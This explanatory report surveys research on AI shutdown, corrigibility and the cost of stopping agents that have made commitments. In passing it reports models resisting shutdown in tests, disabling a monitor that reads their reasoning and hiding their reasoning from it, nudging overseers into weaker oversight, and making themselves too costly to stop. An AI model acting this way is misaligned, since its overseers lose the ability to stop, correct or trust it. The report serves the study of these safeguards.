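# AI agents that accept shutdown but become too costly to stop

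## Accepting a halt and leaving a recoverable world

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement, using tools such as web browsers, payment accounts and other software. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies switch off dangerous machinery, distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots because agents take actions that chatbots only describe. An agent's *overseer* is the person or organisation entitled to order it to stop. A *halt* occurs when the agent stops acting, whatever state the world is in at that point. Much of the research on stopping AI concerns whether an agent will accept a halt, but an agent that accepts every halt can still leave behind a situation that is hard for people to live with.

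In *Abortable plans*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of an AI that is told to paint a car pink. The AI builds nanomachines, microscopic devices that copy themselves, to do the painting. When somebody presses its shutdown button, the AI suspends itself to disk and takes no further action. The nanomachines it has already built may carry on, because the button acts only on the AI.

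Yudkowsky's alternative is an *abortable* plan, one that people can readily switch to having very low net impact on the world. An AI with an abort button builds the nanomachines from the start so that one instruction makes all of them, including copies, quietly self-destruct. The half-finished paint job and the abort should together have minimum impact. This asks less of the AI than low impact throughout, because an abortable plan may change a great deal as long as people can make that switch at any time. Low impact throughout is the aim of a wider family of proposals. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates that aim with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks copy themselves and keep overfilling a cauldron.

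A plan for safely aborting the AI's actions has to exist before anyone needs it. After a plain shutdown, the AI is no longer running to devise one, and its overseers may not understand technology such as nanomachines well enough to do so themselves. Telling the AI only to shut down can also be dangerous. According to Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, a powerful agent with that as its only goal might build a second agent to take over all the matter in the universe, so that nothing could ever switch the first one back on. The article says a better goal would reward the agent for safely aborting all its earlier plans and actions.

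Ordinary software agents leave the same kind of residue as the hypothetical nanomachines. Perez observes that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and that a clean stop must close each of these. Reversing the agent's last command may not help much. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on agents that work with little supervision, gives two everyday examples: reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a software release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has copied.

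A *commitment* is anything the agent has done that will cause a loss if the agent later stops, such as signing a contract, starting a process or replacing a system. The *exit cost* is the total loss caused by stopping the agent now. It includes the losses from unwinding commitments and replacing the agent's work, but not money already spent, which is gone whether or not the agent stops. *Recoverability* is how well people can return the world to an acceptable state after a halt, with losses they can bear. Research has tended to neglect what happens when agents stop. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works bearing on agents that carry information and obligations from one session to the next. They found more work on accumulating and retrieving such records than on governing, recovering or giving them up.

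### Four combinations

Acceptance of a halt and recoverability vary separately, which gives four cases.

| | People can restore an acceptable state | People cannot restore it at a cost they can bear |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent accepts a halt** | An agent drafts purchase orders for staff to check. The staff stop it and write the orders themselves. | The car-painting AI suspends itself when someone presses the button. Its nanomachines go on copying themselves. |
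| **The agent does not accept a halt** | An agent working through maths problems disables its own shutdown script. A technician cuts the power and loses an unfinished worksheet. | An agent diverts a country's electricity to its own computers and blocks attempts to stop it. Engineers finally cut it off, but the desalination plants are down and the taps are dry. |

Some cases in this table already have real counterparts. The purchase-order agent resembles one that the food distributor GrubMarket has introduced. That agent prepares orders from supplier documents, and staff can review each draft before creating an order, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders*. The maths case comes from an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models kept answering questions after a warning that the next request would trigger their shutdown.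 Thorstad's sceptical review, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), points out that nothing in that task could have caused significant harm. The desalination case adapts a scenario of Perez's by adding the resistance. In the original, stopping the agent does little to help immediately because water capacity returns over days and the population has no other supply in the meantime.

An agent that does not accept a halt can still be stopped from outside. Perez distinguishes the model, which only produces text requesting an action, from the program around it, which holds the accounts and passwords and carries the action out. Revoking a password or cutting a connection stops the program whatever the model produces. This can halt the agent, but it does not make the world the agent leaves behind recoverable.

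That column also depends on more than the agent. Losing a desalination plant is an emergency for a country unless its reservoirs are full, in which case it is a nuisance. So an agent can move from the left column to the right without changing its behaviour, because the people around it have let their other arrangements lapse. Someone who looked only at how the agent responds to orders would miss this change.

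*Corrigibility* is usually defined as an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. In a leading statement of the problem, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, designers want an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent could meet all three conditions and still leave a disaster behind, because none of them concerns the state of the world after the agent shuts down.

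### A purchasing agent for a grocery chain

A regional grocery chain, for example, hands its purchasing to an agent. The agent forecasts each store's sales, negotiates with suppliers and signs supply contracts in the chain's name. It places standing orders, which repeat until someone cancels them. It has replaced the chain's stock software and now keeps the only current record of what is in the warehouse and on the shelves. It also directs two sub-agents, one that arranges deliveries to the stores and one that handles suppliers' queries and invoices. The overseer is the chain's operations director.

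The agent obeys every order. It drops a supplier when the director tells it to, and when asked what it has signed, it produces the complete list. An order to stop would immediately halt it and both sub-agents. If the sub-agents carried on ordering vegetables, the agent would not really have stopped. In *Human Control*, a mathematical treatment of shutdown, Carey and Everitt (2023) likewise count a system as shut down only when its sub-agents are too.

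Suppose the director orders the shutdown on a Monday night. On Tuesday, trucks deliver goods under standing orders that nobody has adjusted, and the contracts still bind the chain. Store managers cannot look up their stock, and nobody has planned the next deliveries. These problems arose without the agent disobeying or scheming beforehand. Each contract and standing order made sense at the time, and the director was glad to be rid of the old software.

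Companies already delegate most of the tasks in the example to AI agents. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (July 2026) reported that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI to negotiate binding deals with suppliers, at a volume no human team could handle. Andon Labs comes closer to the example. According to Fortune (2026), it runs shops and cafés through a lead agent, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. When one café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. At the company's San Francisco store, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so after a halt the company would still have two employees but no manager for them, which is a commitment in the sense above.

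### What "irrational to stop" means

Suppose the director discovers that the agent has a fault, such as consistently buying too much fresh produce, much of which the chain throws away. The director would now prefer never to have installed the agent, but stopping it on Monday night may still be a mistake.

To say that stopping is irrational is to say only that the overseer now expects to do better by letting the agent continue than by stopping it. Write *C* for how well the overseer expects things to go from today if the agent continues, and *S* for how well they would go from today if it stops. Stopping is irrational when

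*C* > *S*.

There is a third value, *N*, for how things would be going from today if nobody had ever deployed the agent. The director cannot choose *N* any more, so it has no place in the decision. It does matter for judging how the chain got here. The case of the wasted produce has the order

*N* > *C* > *S*.

An agent is *indispensable* when shutting it down would do so much harm that an informed overseer prefers to let it run, even though its running does harm and never starting it would have been better.

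If the agent does its work well, the order is more likely to be *C* > *N* > *S*. Even then, if its work deteriorates, *C* can fall below *N* while staying above *S*. The agent is then doing net harm, but stopping it is still the worse choice. The gap between *N* and *S* is how much harm an agent can do without becoming worth stopping. If people can easily recover from a halt, *S* is close to *N* and the gap is small. Each new commitment that would be hard to undo lowers *S* and widens the gap.

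The comparison also considers only stopping now. The director may be able to run the agent for another month while the staff rebuild a stock system, after which *S* would be higher. The result depends, too, on what the overseer counts. A director who ignores the losses of suppliers, or of shoppers in a town with one grocery, will reach a different answer from one who includes them.

### Restarting a task is a different problem

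Software engineers also use "recoverability", but for something nearly opposite. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses it to mean a system's ability, after an interruption, either to choose a sound point from which to resume and a permitted way of resuming, or to withhold automatic continuation. In the paper's example, an agent editing a document saves an approved version, then saves an exploratory edit that fails a check, and then a tool breaks. Starting again would waste the approved work, and loading the newest save would bring back the bad edit. The system should go back to the approved version, provided the approval still holds and the rules permit a retry.

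For the grocery chain, this kind of recoverability would restore the agent after a crash in the middle of a negotiation. It might also stop the agent from placing an order twice, since Zhang and Liu warn that retrying a call that has already changed something outside the system can duplicate the operation. But a director who wants to shut the agent down for good needs another way to keep the shelves stocked, and the agent's saved state doesn't provide one.

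### Whether oversight can fail without resistance

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives two reasons why ending an agent may be costly or impractical. The agent may be able to resist, or it may work in a setting where ending it would cause significant economic losses. Either can occur without the other, and only the second applies to the grocery agent. Carey and Everitt found mathematically that an agent can still escape shutdown by making itself indispensable, even if it obeys every shutdown request and the human makes the request whenever it is needed. To prevent this, they add a condition called caution, which limits how badly off a shutdown may leave the human.

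Policy work has begun to treat accepting a halt and leaving a recoverable world as separate duties. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than a hundred contributors, defines interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. It holds whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reverting the agent's effects when necessary, "and not only halting its execution". It leaves to future work how to retire an agent safely, including its sub-agents and background tasks. Its controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but a purchasing agent that has made a long series of sensible contracts may be none of these. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that automatic kill switches require someone to anticipate and specify the triggering events. Such a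 switch might never stop the purchasing agent, because no single event looks like a trigger.

It is unclear whether oversight can fail when the agent never resists shutdown. There is a decent case that it cannot. A hospital cannot safely switch off its electricity, yet nobody concludes that it has lost control of its wiring, and a director who weighs the consequences of stopping a flawed agent and keeps it running is arguably doing the overseer's job. The case that oversight can fail is that shutdown was supposed to be the remedy if the agent turned out badly, and the director has gradually lost that remedy through a series of reasonable contracts, without ever deciding to give it up. The answer depends a good deal on how large the losses from stopping an agent become in practice, and on whether overseers could have limited them without giving up most of the agent's benefits.

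## Getting the agent to accept a halt

So far, this report has assumed that the grocery chain's purchasing agent stops whenever the director tells it to. Simple software obeys its off switch because it can do nothing else. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent may not obey once it is capable enough to consider other options, such as disabling its shutdown code, talking its programmers out of using it, or building other agents that have no off switch. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do any of these, because it will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, by continuing to run. Some models have already resisted shutdown in tests. In the main trials of *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), seven models together failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of tasks, and the worst rate for a single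 model was 11.7%.

### Five conditions

Soares and colleagues describe an agent's goal with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. The agent picks whatever action has the highest expected score. The programmers have written one function, *U*<sub>N</sub>, for normal operation. It is their first attempt and may be wrong, which is why they want an off switch. They have a second function, *U*<sub>S</sub>, that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine the two into one function that meets five conditions:

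1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises *U*<sub>N</sub>.

The ban on provoking a shutdown guards against an agent that badly wants the button pressed but cannot reach it. Such an agent might deliberately do something harmful to alarm its programmers into pressing it. The condition on sub-agents matters for the grocery chain because its agent directs two of them.

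Soares and colleagues want an agent that never has an incentive to mislead people, so they reject the approach of adding penalties to its utility function for deceiving the programmers, blocking the shutdown button and so on. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The agent would still gain from misleading people, so it would search for ways to do so that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception.

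The five conditions apply in all circumstances, but Thorstad requires the agent to accept shutdown only within a set of circumstances, *C*, that designers choose. He drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since an agent whose actions are about to cause a catastrophe does nothing wrong by encouraging people to stop it. He focuses on cases where continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, and he thinks the standard arguments have not shown that obedience is hard to achieve in those cases.

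This has some merit, since a purchasing agent told to stop halfway through paying a supplier might do better to finish the payment. But someone has to judge whether the present case falls within *C*, and letting the agent judge gives it a reason to refuse.

### Compensating the agent for stopping

Suppose the designers give the agent its normal score if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. If the agent expects a score of 100 from carrying on, it has a reason to prevent a shutdown that would score only 20, and a reason to get the button pressed if shutting down would score 500. Setting the shutdown score at exactly 100 would remove both reasons, but only until the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery and then has much more to lose by shutting down.

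*Utility indifference*, a technique that Soares and colleagues take from their co-author Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payment as prospects change. In their simplified model, the agent takes a first action *a*<sub>1</sub>, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. Its utility is

*U* = *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button,

*U* = *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*<sub>1</sub>) if somebody does,

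where the compensating term is

*f*(*a*<sub>1</sub>) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; *a*<sub>1</sub>] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | pressed; *a*<sub>1</sub>].

E stands for the expected value. The term *f* gives the agent the utility it would have expected without the press, minus the utility it expects from shutting down. If the agent expects 100 from carrying on and 20 from shutting down, *f* is 80, and the agent expects 100 whether or not the press comes. If the expected utility of carrying on rises to 300, *f* rises to 280. The agent therefore won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. When the press comes, the agent shuts down, because it can no longer alter *f* and can only improve *U*<sub>S</sub>.

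The compensation also covers losses that the agent should have avoided. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button. Suppose this extra work would lower *U*<sub>N</sub> by 1 point, and leaving it out would lower *U*<sub>S</sub> by 1,000 points in a shutdown. The agent leaves it out, because *f* would make up the 1,000 points if the button were pressed, and the agent would keep the 1 point either way. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes the same choice however small the gain in *U*<sub>N</sub> and however large the loss in *U*<sub>S</sub>. The agent therefore breaks the condition on sub-agents because it is indifferent to the button.

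A second failure is that compensating the agent for a shutdown gives it a motive to get itself shut down after any bad news. For example, an agent that will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails expects 5. It can raise this to 10 by building a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 when the button isn't pressed. Its compensation for a press equals that expectation, so it gets 10 after tails too.

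Later designs fix some of these problems. Carey and Everitt describe a variant called causal indifference, which gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building sub-agents that ignore it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that satisfy all five conditions and a sixth that the paper adds. Carey and Everitt still judged in 2023 that no algorithm yet met all the criteria in Soares and colleagues' broader, informal definition of corrigibility. That definition also requires the agent not to deceive its programmers and to repair or report broken safety measures.

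The state an agent leaves behind when it halts depends on the shutdown utility function, *U*<sub>S</sub>. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers have a good one, though they call this assumption unrealistic. They leave open whether an agent that has half built a building should let go of its machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or take down what it has built, which would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days. Utility indifference may make matters worse, because until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that believes nobody ever will. A purchasing agent would sign a three-year contract for a tiny discount, as if it were certain to be running for all three years.

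### Making the agent unsure what people want

An indifferent agent has no reason to resist or value its off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for an agent that would want people to be able to switch it off. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is not sure what that is. It can act at once, which bypasses the human; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which scores 0.

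Say the purchasing agent is considering a large cheese contract. It thinks there is a 75% chance that the contract is worth +40 to the director and a 25% chance that it is worth −60. The contract could be worth −60 because the director may be planning to close the cheese counters. The director knows which value is correct.

| The agent's choice | Director wants the cheese (75%) | Director does not (25%) | Expected value |
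|---|---|---|---|
| Sign at once | +40 | −60 | 15 |
| Propose and wait | +40 | 0 | 30 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 15 more than signing because the director will stop the agent exactly when the contract is bad. In general, if the human always decides correctly, waiting beats the next best choice by the expected gain from the good cases (here 0.75 × 40 = 30) or the expected loss from the bad ones (0.25 × 60 = 15), whichever is smaller. This advantage is zero if the agent is sure which kind of case it faces, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is never negative and is positive whenever the agent thinks both kinds are possible.

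The result depends on the human deciding well. If the director makes the wrong call with probability *e*, waiting is worth 30 − 45*e*, so the agent does better to sign without asking if *e* is above one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, but they also find that the agent has less reason to defer to a person who makes more mistakes. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

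Designers cannot solve this problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what people want will also propose bad actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from. Their result assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information. If the agent had other sources, it might disable the switch, get the information from them, and then decide for itself.

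A more basic objection is that people most need an off switch when something has gone wrong inside the agent, and the fault may be in its beliefs about what they want. Suppose a programming error makes the purchasing agent 99.9% sure that the director wants the cheese. By the same arithmetic, it will now defer only to a director who errs less than about 0.15% of the time. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues more generally that a shutdown button should work even if the designers made critical errors in specifying the agent's initial beliefs or its reward. It proposes giving the agent a small, verified module that watches for shutdown commands and can override it, and a slight incentive to keep that module in place even when much else is wrong.

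The game scores switching the agent off as 0, whatever state the agent leaves behind. This causes no mathematical problem, because the other scores then measure how much better or worse things go than if the agent stops. But when stopping would be disastrous, carrying on gets a high score. If the shops could not order food without the agent, almost any contract would score above 0, and a rational director would leave the agent running. The agent would still pass the test, which only requires it to let the director choose.

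### Three theorems about preferring to run or stop

Both methods so far assume an agent that maximises expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that the difficulty mostly remains for agents that satisfy weaker conditions.

In his first theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. It will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and try to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed. The theorem assumes six conditions, most of them mild, such as that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and favors a higher chance of getting the outcome it prefers. The most disputed condition is that the agent does not mind tampering with the button as such.

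A safe agent would therefore have no preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem shows that this would be rare for an agent with *complete* preferences, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent. In his example, an agent whose job is to discover facts may run for a short or a long time and find zero to five facts. For a given length of run, it always prefers more facts. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. Then it must prefer a long run with three facts to the short run with three. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent about at most six of them. In the other pairs, at least 30, it has a reason to hurry or delay its shutdown.

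Interfering with a shutdown button takes time and effort, but the third theorem shows that a patient agent, one willing to give something up now for more later, may do it anyway. If an agent would forgo 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step, then under Thornley's conditions it would also forgo 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up to control the button, and an agent without patience would be of little use.

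Thornley thinks training an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button may help but cannot give much assurance. Trainers can penalise the agent for blocking the button, misleading its users and any other method they think of. But they cannot currently tell whether it has learned to leave the button alone or only to avoid the penalised methods, or whether what it has learned will hold when much more is at stake than in training.

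Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. A shutdown request is evidence that something is wrong, so it should change what the agent expects to happen if it carries on. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also not be indifferent between complying with a request and sabotaging the button after hearing one, so it will not meet the disputed condition.

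This is a good reply as long as training has given the agent some regard for what people want. Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if training fails to do this, so the two disagree more about how badly training is likely to go than about the mathematics.

None of this covers what happens after the halt. In Thornley's decision tree, a branch ends once someone presses the button, and his proofs don't depend on anything after that.

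### Training agents not to care how long they run

Thornley proposes giving up completeness by training agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent and everything it does until it shuts down. The fact-finding agent would prefer five facts to four when both runs were the same length, but it would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however many facts each contained. Thornley defines preference by behaviour alone, so an agent prefers an option if it reliably picks it and lacks a preference if it picks at random. He argues that, under some further conditions, such an agent would act as if it had no influence over when it shuts down, and would not spend effort trying to change the timing.

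To train this, designers put the agent through the same small task many times, without letting it remember earlier rounds, and reduce the reward for run lengths that it has chosen often. In the version that Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) use in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the agent collects coins, and the reward in round *i* is

λ<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × (*c*/*m*).

Here *c* is the value of the coins the agent collects, *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *a* is how many times it has already chosen this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the short run in rounds one and two would get 0.9 times the basic reward for choosing it again in round three, and about 1.11 times for switching to the long run. The agent does not remember its earlier choices,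 so it cannot alternate. Its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

Thornley and four colleagues first tried this in 2025, on simple agents that learned to navigate a single gridworld, a small board of squares. They also proved that an agent does best under this reward if it randomises fully over how long it runs before shutdown and collects everything available in the time it has. Their work left open whether the training would carry over to new situations and more capable systems. Cullen and colleagues trained neural-network agents on 976 boards, each with a button the agent could step on to delay its shutdown, and tested them on 200 others of the same kind. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the task and tested it on 1,000 more.

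Each agent received two scores. *Usefulness* is the share of available coins it collected, given the run length it chose. *Neutrality* is how random its choice of length was, from 0 if it always chose the same length to 1 if it split its choices evenly between two. PPO and A2C are two standard training algorithms.

| | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, same-length training | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, same-length training |
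|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gridworld agent (PPO)** | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| **Gridworld agent (A2C)** | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| **Language model** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

After ordinary training, the language model delayed its shutdown in all 1,000 tests. After same-length training, it delayed shutdown in 436, and always took the best coin for the length it had chosen. The gridworld agents even became more useful on new boards, perhaps because some randomness kept them from memorising the old ones.

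Cullen and colleagues then tested the language model on 100 scenarios closer to the real concern, in which it could earn more on average by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The ordinarily trained model did this 91% of the time, and the model trained with their method did it 47% of the time. This is an improvement, but roughly what choosing at random would produce. The option that kept the overseer in place earned more for any given run length, so an agent that behaved as Thornley's theory predicts would have chosen it every time. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether their training also makes the model treat the chance of shutdown as fixed when outcomes are uncertain, which the theory requires.

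Thorstad objects that neutral agents can perform poorly. If pressing the delay button gives access to a thousand times as many coins, a fully neutral agent still presses it only half the time. The usefulness score misses this loss because it compares the agent only with others that ran for equally long. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They cite Thornley's argument that in realistic settings, where an agent cannot pick its own lifespan, a neutral agent would plan about as well as one that took its chances of shutdown as given. They intend to test this. Hudson (2026) argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that a neutral agent may not be safely corrigible, because it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

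The experiments count coins up to shutdown and leave nothing to clean up. In principle, an agent's preferences between runs of the same length could also cover what it leaves behind. For example, a purchasing agent could prefer a six-month run that ended with a stock record the staff could read over one that didn't. Thornley's proposal allows this preference but does not require it, and it equally allows an agent to prefer the run with the most unbreakable contracts.

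### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's own method converts almost any goal into one that leads the agent to accept correction. In the paper's main example, an agent heads for a target square. The direct route crosses a square that may trigger a shutdown request, and a detour leads past a button that disables such requests. The conversion has three steps.

First, the designers let the agent refuse requests for free. It now has no reason to take the detour, since refusing is easier. Second, they estimate how well each action would serve the original goal *if the agent refused*, and pay it that amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether it refuses or not. The agent cares only about this immediate payment. Third, they add a small bonus, δ, for accepting requests. Writing *Q* for the estimate, the new reward is

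*R* = *Q*(action, with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts requests,

and the same without δ if it refuses. The numbers below are invented, with a bonus of 0.1, but they follow the ranking in Hudson's example.

| The agent's choice | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
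| Detour, accept requests | 8 | 8.1 |

Under both the original goal and the new one, the agent does best to go straight to the target. The new goal changes its best response to a halt from refusing to accepting.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until a request arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have under the old one. The proof assumes that the original goal does not include its own survival, that requests come through a channel the designers have designated, and that disrupting this channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. The performance claim also requires an action to have the same effects whichever goal the agent holds. This could fail if people treat corrigible agents differently, though Hudson expects people to be more cooperative with them. To cover sub-agents, Hudson also lets the agent refuse requests on their behalf without penalty,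 and sets a penalty for creating incorrigible ones that is larger than anything the agent could gain by doing so. This version assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, but nobody has such a list. Hudson suggests starting with any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

In gridworld tests, agents with the converted goal usually accepted shutdown through the designated channel and disabled a second, unauthorised channel, as intended. Agents trained in other ways almost never did both. In a second task, accepting an update changed which fruit the agent would pick. Agents with the converted goal came closest to the intended behaviour there, but agents given a large reward for accepting updates did about as well.

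Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down before they could answer if it detected an intent to cheat. When Hudson told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. When the instructions described the converted goal instead, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated in about 90% of cases, and the monitor caught nearly all of it.

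These effects are large, but Hudson produced them by instructing the models, without training them on the converted goal. They show that the models can follow a description of that goal. The experiment also did not include a comparison group given a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone, which might have worked just as well.

Hudson says designers who want a shutdown to do no harm, as Carey and Everitt require, should build that into the original goal before converting it. They would need to, because the converted agent is rewarded for each action according to what that action would be worth if the agent refused every request to stop. So it plans as though it will never stop, which makes the three-year contract attractive again. Hudson grants that an agent may make shutdown harder as a side effect, and recommends combining the method with research on cautious agents.

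### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes deliberately violating one of the five conditions by making shutdown the AI's primary goal. Martin and colleagues and Goldstein and Robinson had earlier proposed giving an AI this goal. The AI's second choice is to be helpful, which it does as long as it cannot reach the off switch.

The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, closed software environments that limit what it can do. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits between the inner sandbox and the outer one. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, and the inner one just weak enough that any AI with dangerous abilities could break out of it. If they are worried about unrestricted web access, for example, they can set up a public web page that shuts the AI down the first time it visits, and tell the AI the address.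 An AI that gains access to the web will visit the page and switch itself off. A less capable AI will try for a while, give up, and get on with its work.

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI, provided that for every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level such that:

- any AI at or above the lower level can get out of the inner sandbox;
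- developers try out and finish evaluating an AI between the two levels before they build anything stronger;
- that AI does break out and press the button immediately;
- the developers then stop building stronger ones.

He does not expect all of these assumptions to hold. Abilities may increase suddenly, designers may overlook a dangerous one, and training may produce an AI that lacks the goal they intended. The last assumption, about people, may also fail, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

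Giving an agent the goal of being shut down is a safeguard against unexpectedly capable AI, but it is less obviously suited to a director who wants to replace a mediocre purchasing agent. The agent would readily accept an order to stop. But if it could not escape its sandbox, it might also order ten thousand melons to provoke someone into shutting it down.

Conitzer gives more thought than most to how an AI should stop. He wants it to stop "gracefully and quickly", with little influence on the world, and not to shut itself down by blowing up the world. He hopes that research on limiting side effects will help to specify this. For an agent with many commitments, though, stopping gracefully conflicts with stopping quickly. The purchasing agent can stop tonight with its trucks still on the road, or spend weeks closing its contracts first. Conitzer also worries about an AI that fails to reach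 the button for years, while people come to depend on it, and then finally reaches it.

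## Requiring that a halt leave people no worse off

Utility indifference and the other methods for making agents obedient deal with how an agent responds when told to stop, so how people fare afterwards needs a separate requirement. Carey and Everitt included one in a small mathematical model of shutdown, which also makes it easy to see what goes wrong without the requirement.

### The shutdown problem

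The running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Some people value these conversations, and others would be better off without them. By steering the conversation, the chatbot can affect whether the person tells it to stop. It can also affect whether it really stops, since it could open a new chat window and carry on there.

Carey and Everitt reduce such cases to five steps:

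1. The agent makes a first decision, which stands for everything it does before the human decides whether to stop it.
2. The human, who has some information about the agent, either requests shutdown or does not.
3. The agent decides how to respond.
4. The agent and any sub-agents either shut down or keep running.
5. The human ends up with some utility, *U*, a number for how well things have gone.

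The model treats the agent's response and the shutdown itself as separate steps because an agent may try to obey and fail, for example if it has built sub-agents that ignore shutdown commands. The model also covers the case where a human pulls the plug, which shuts the agent down regardless of what it decided.

A utility of 0 is the *neutral level*, the minimum acceptable. An agent is *beneficial* if the human's expected utility is at least 0. For the grocery chain, 0 can represent the outcome if nobody had deployed the purchasing agent.

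The model includes only one shutdown request, but the operations director can stop the purchasing agent on any day. Carey and Everitt answer that each moment can be treated as its own shutdown problem, with everything the agent has done so far as the first decision. An agent might therefore meet their conditions in March and fail them in September, after six more months of signing contracts.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

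Carey and Everitt set three conditions. In the formulas below, *U*<sub>off</sub> is the utility the human would get if the agent shut down.

*Obedience* means that the agent is certain to shut down on request:

P(agent shuts down | do(human requests shutdown)) = 1.

The "do" comes from the mathematics of cause and effect. It means the request happens whether or not this human would ever have made it, so an obedient agent must be ready even for orders that nobody is likely to give.

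*Vigilance* is a condition on the human. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the agent continue is worse in expectation than stopping it:

if E[*U* | information] < E[*U*<sub>off</sub> | information], the human requests shutdown.

A vigilant human may also request shutdown when it isn't needed, and even a human who always requests shutdown counts as vigilant. The agent has to ensure that the human is vigilant, and it could fail to do so by hiding the contracts it has signed. A human who knows more about what the agent is going to do can be vigilant with fewer needless shutdowns.

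*Caution* means that shutting the agent down leaves the human at or above the neutral level in expectation:

E[*U*<sub>off</sub>] ≥ 0.

Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets all three conditions, and they prove that every such agent is beneficial. To follow the proof, sort the situations in which the human might have to decide into two groups. In the first group, stopping is better. A vigilant human asks for it, an obedient agent complies, and the human gets exactly what stopping gives. In the second group, stopping is no better than continuing, so the human expects at least as much as stopping would give, whichever happens. Taking all the situations together,

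E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*<sub>off</sub>] ≥ 0.

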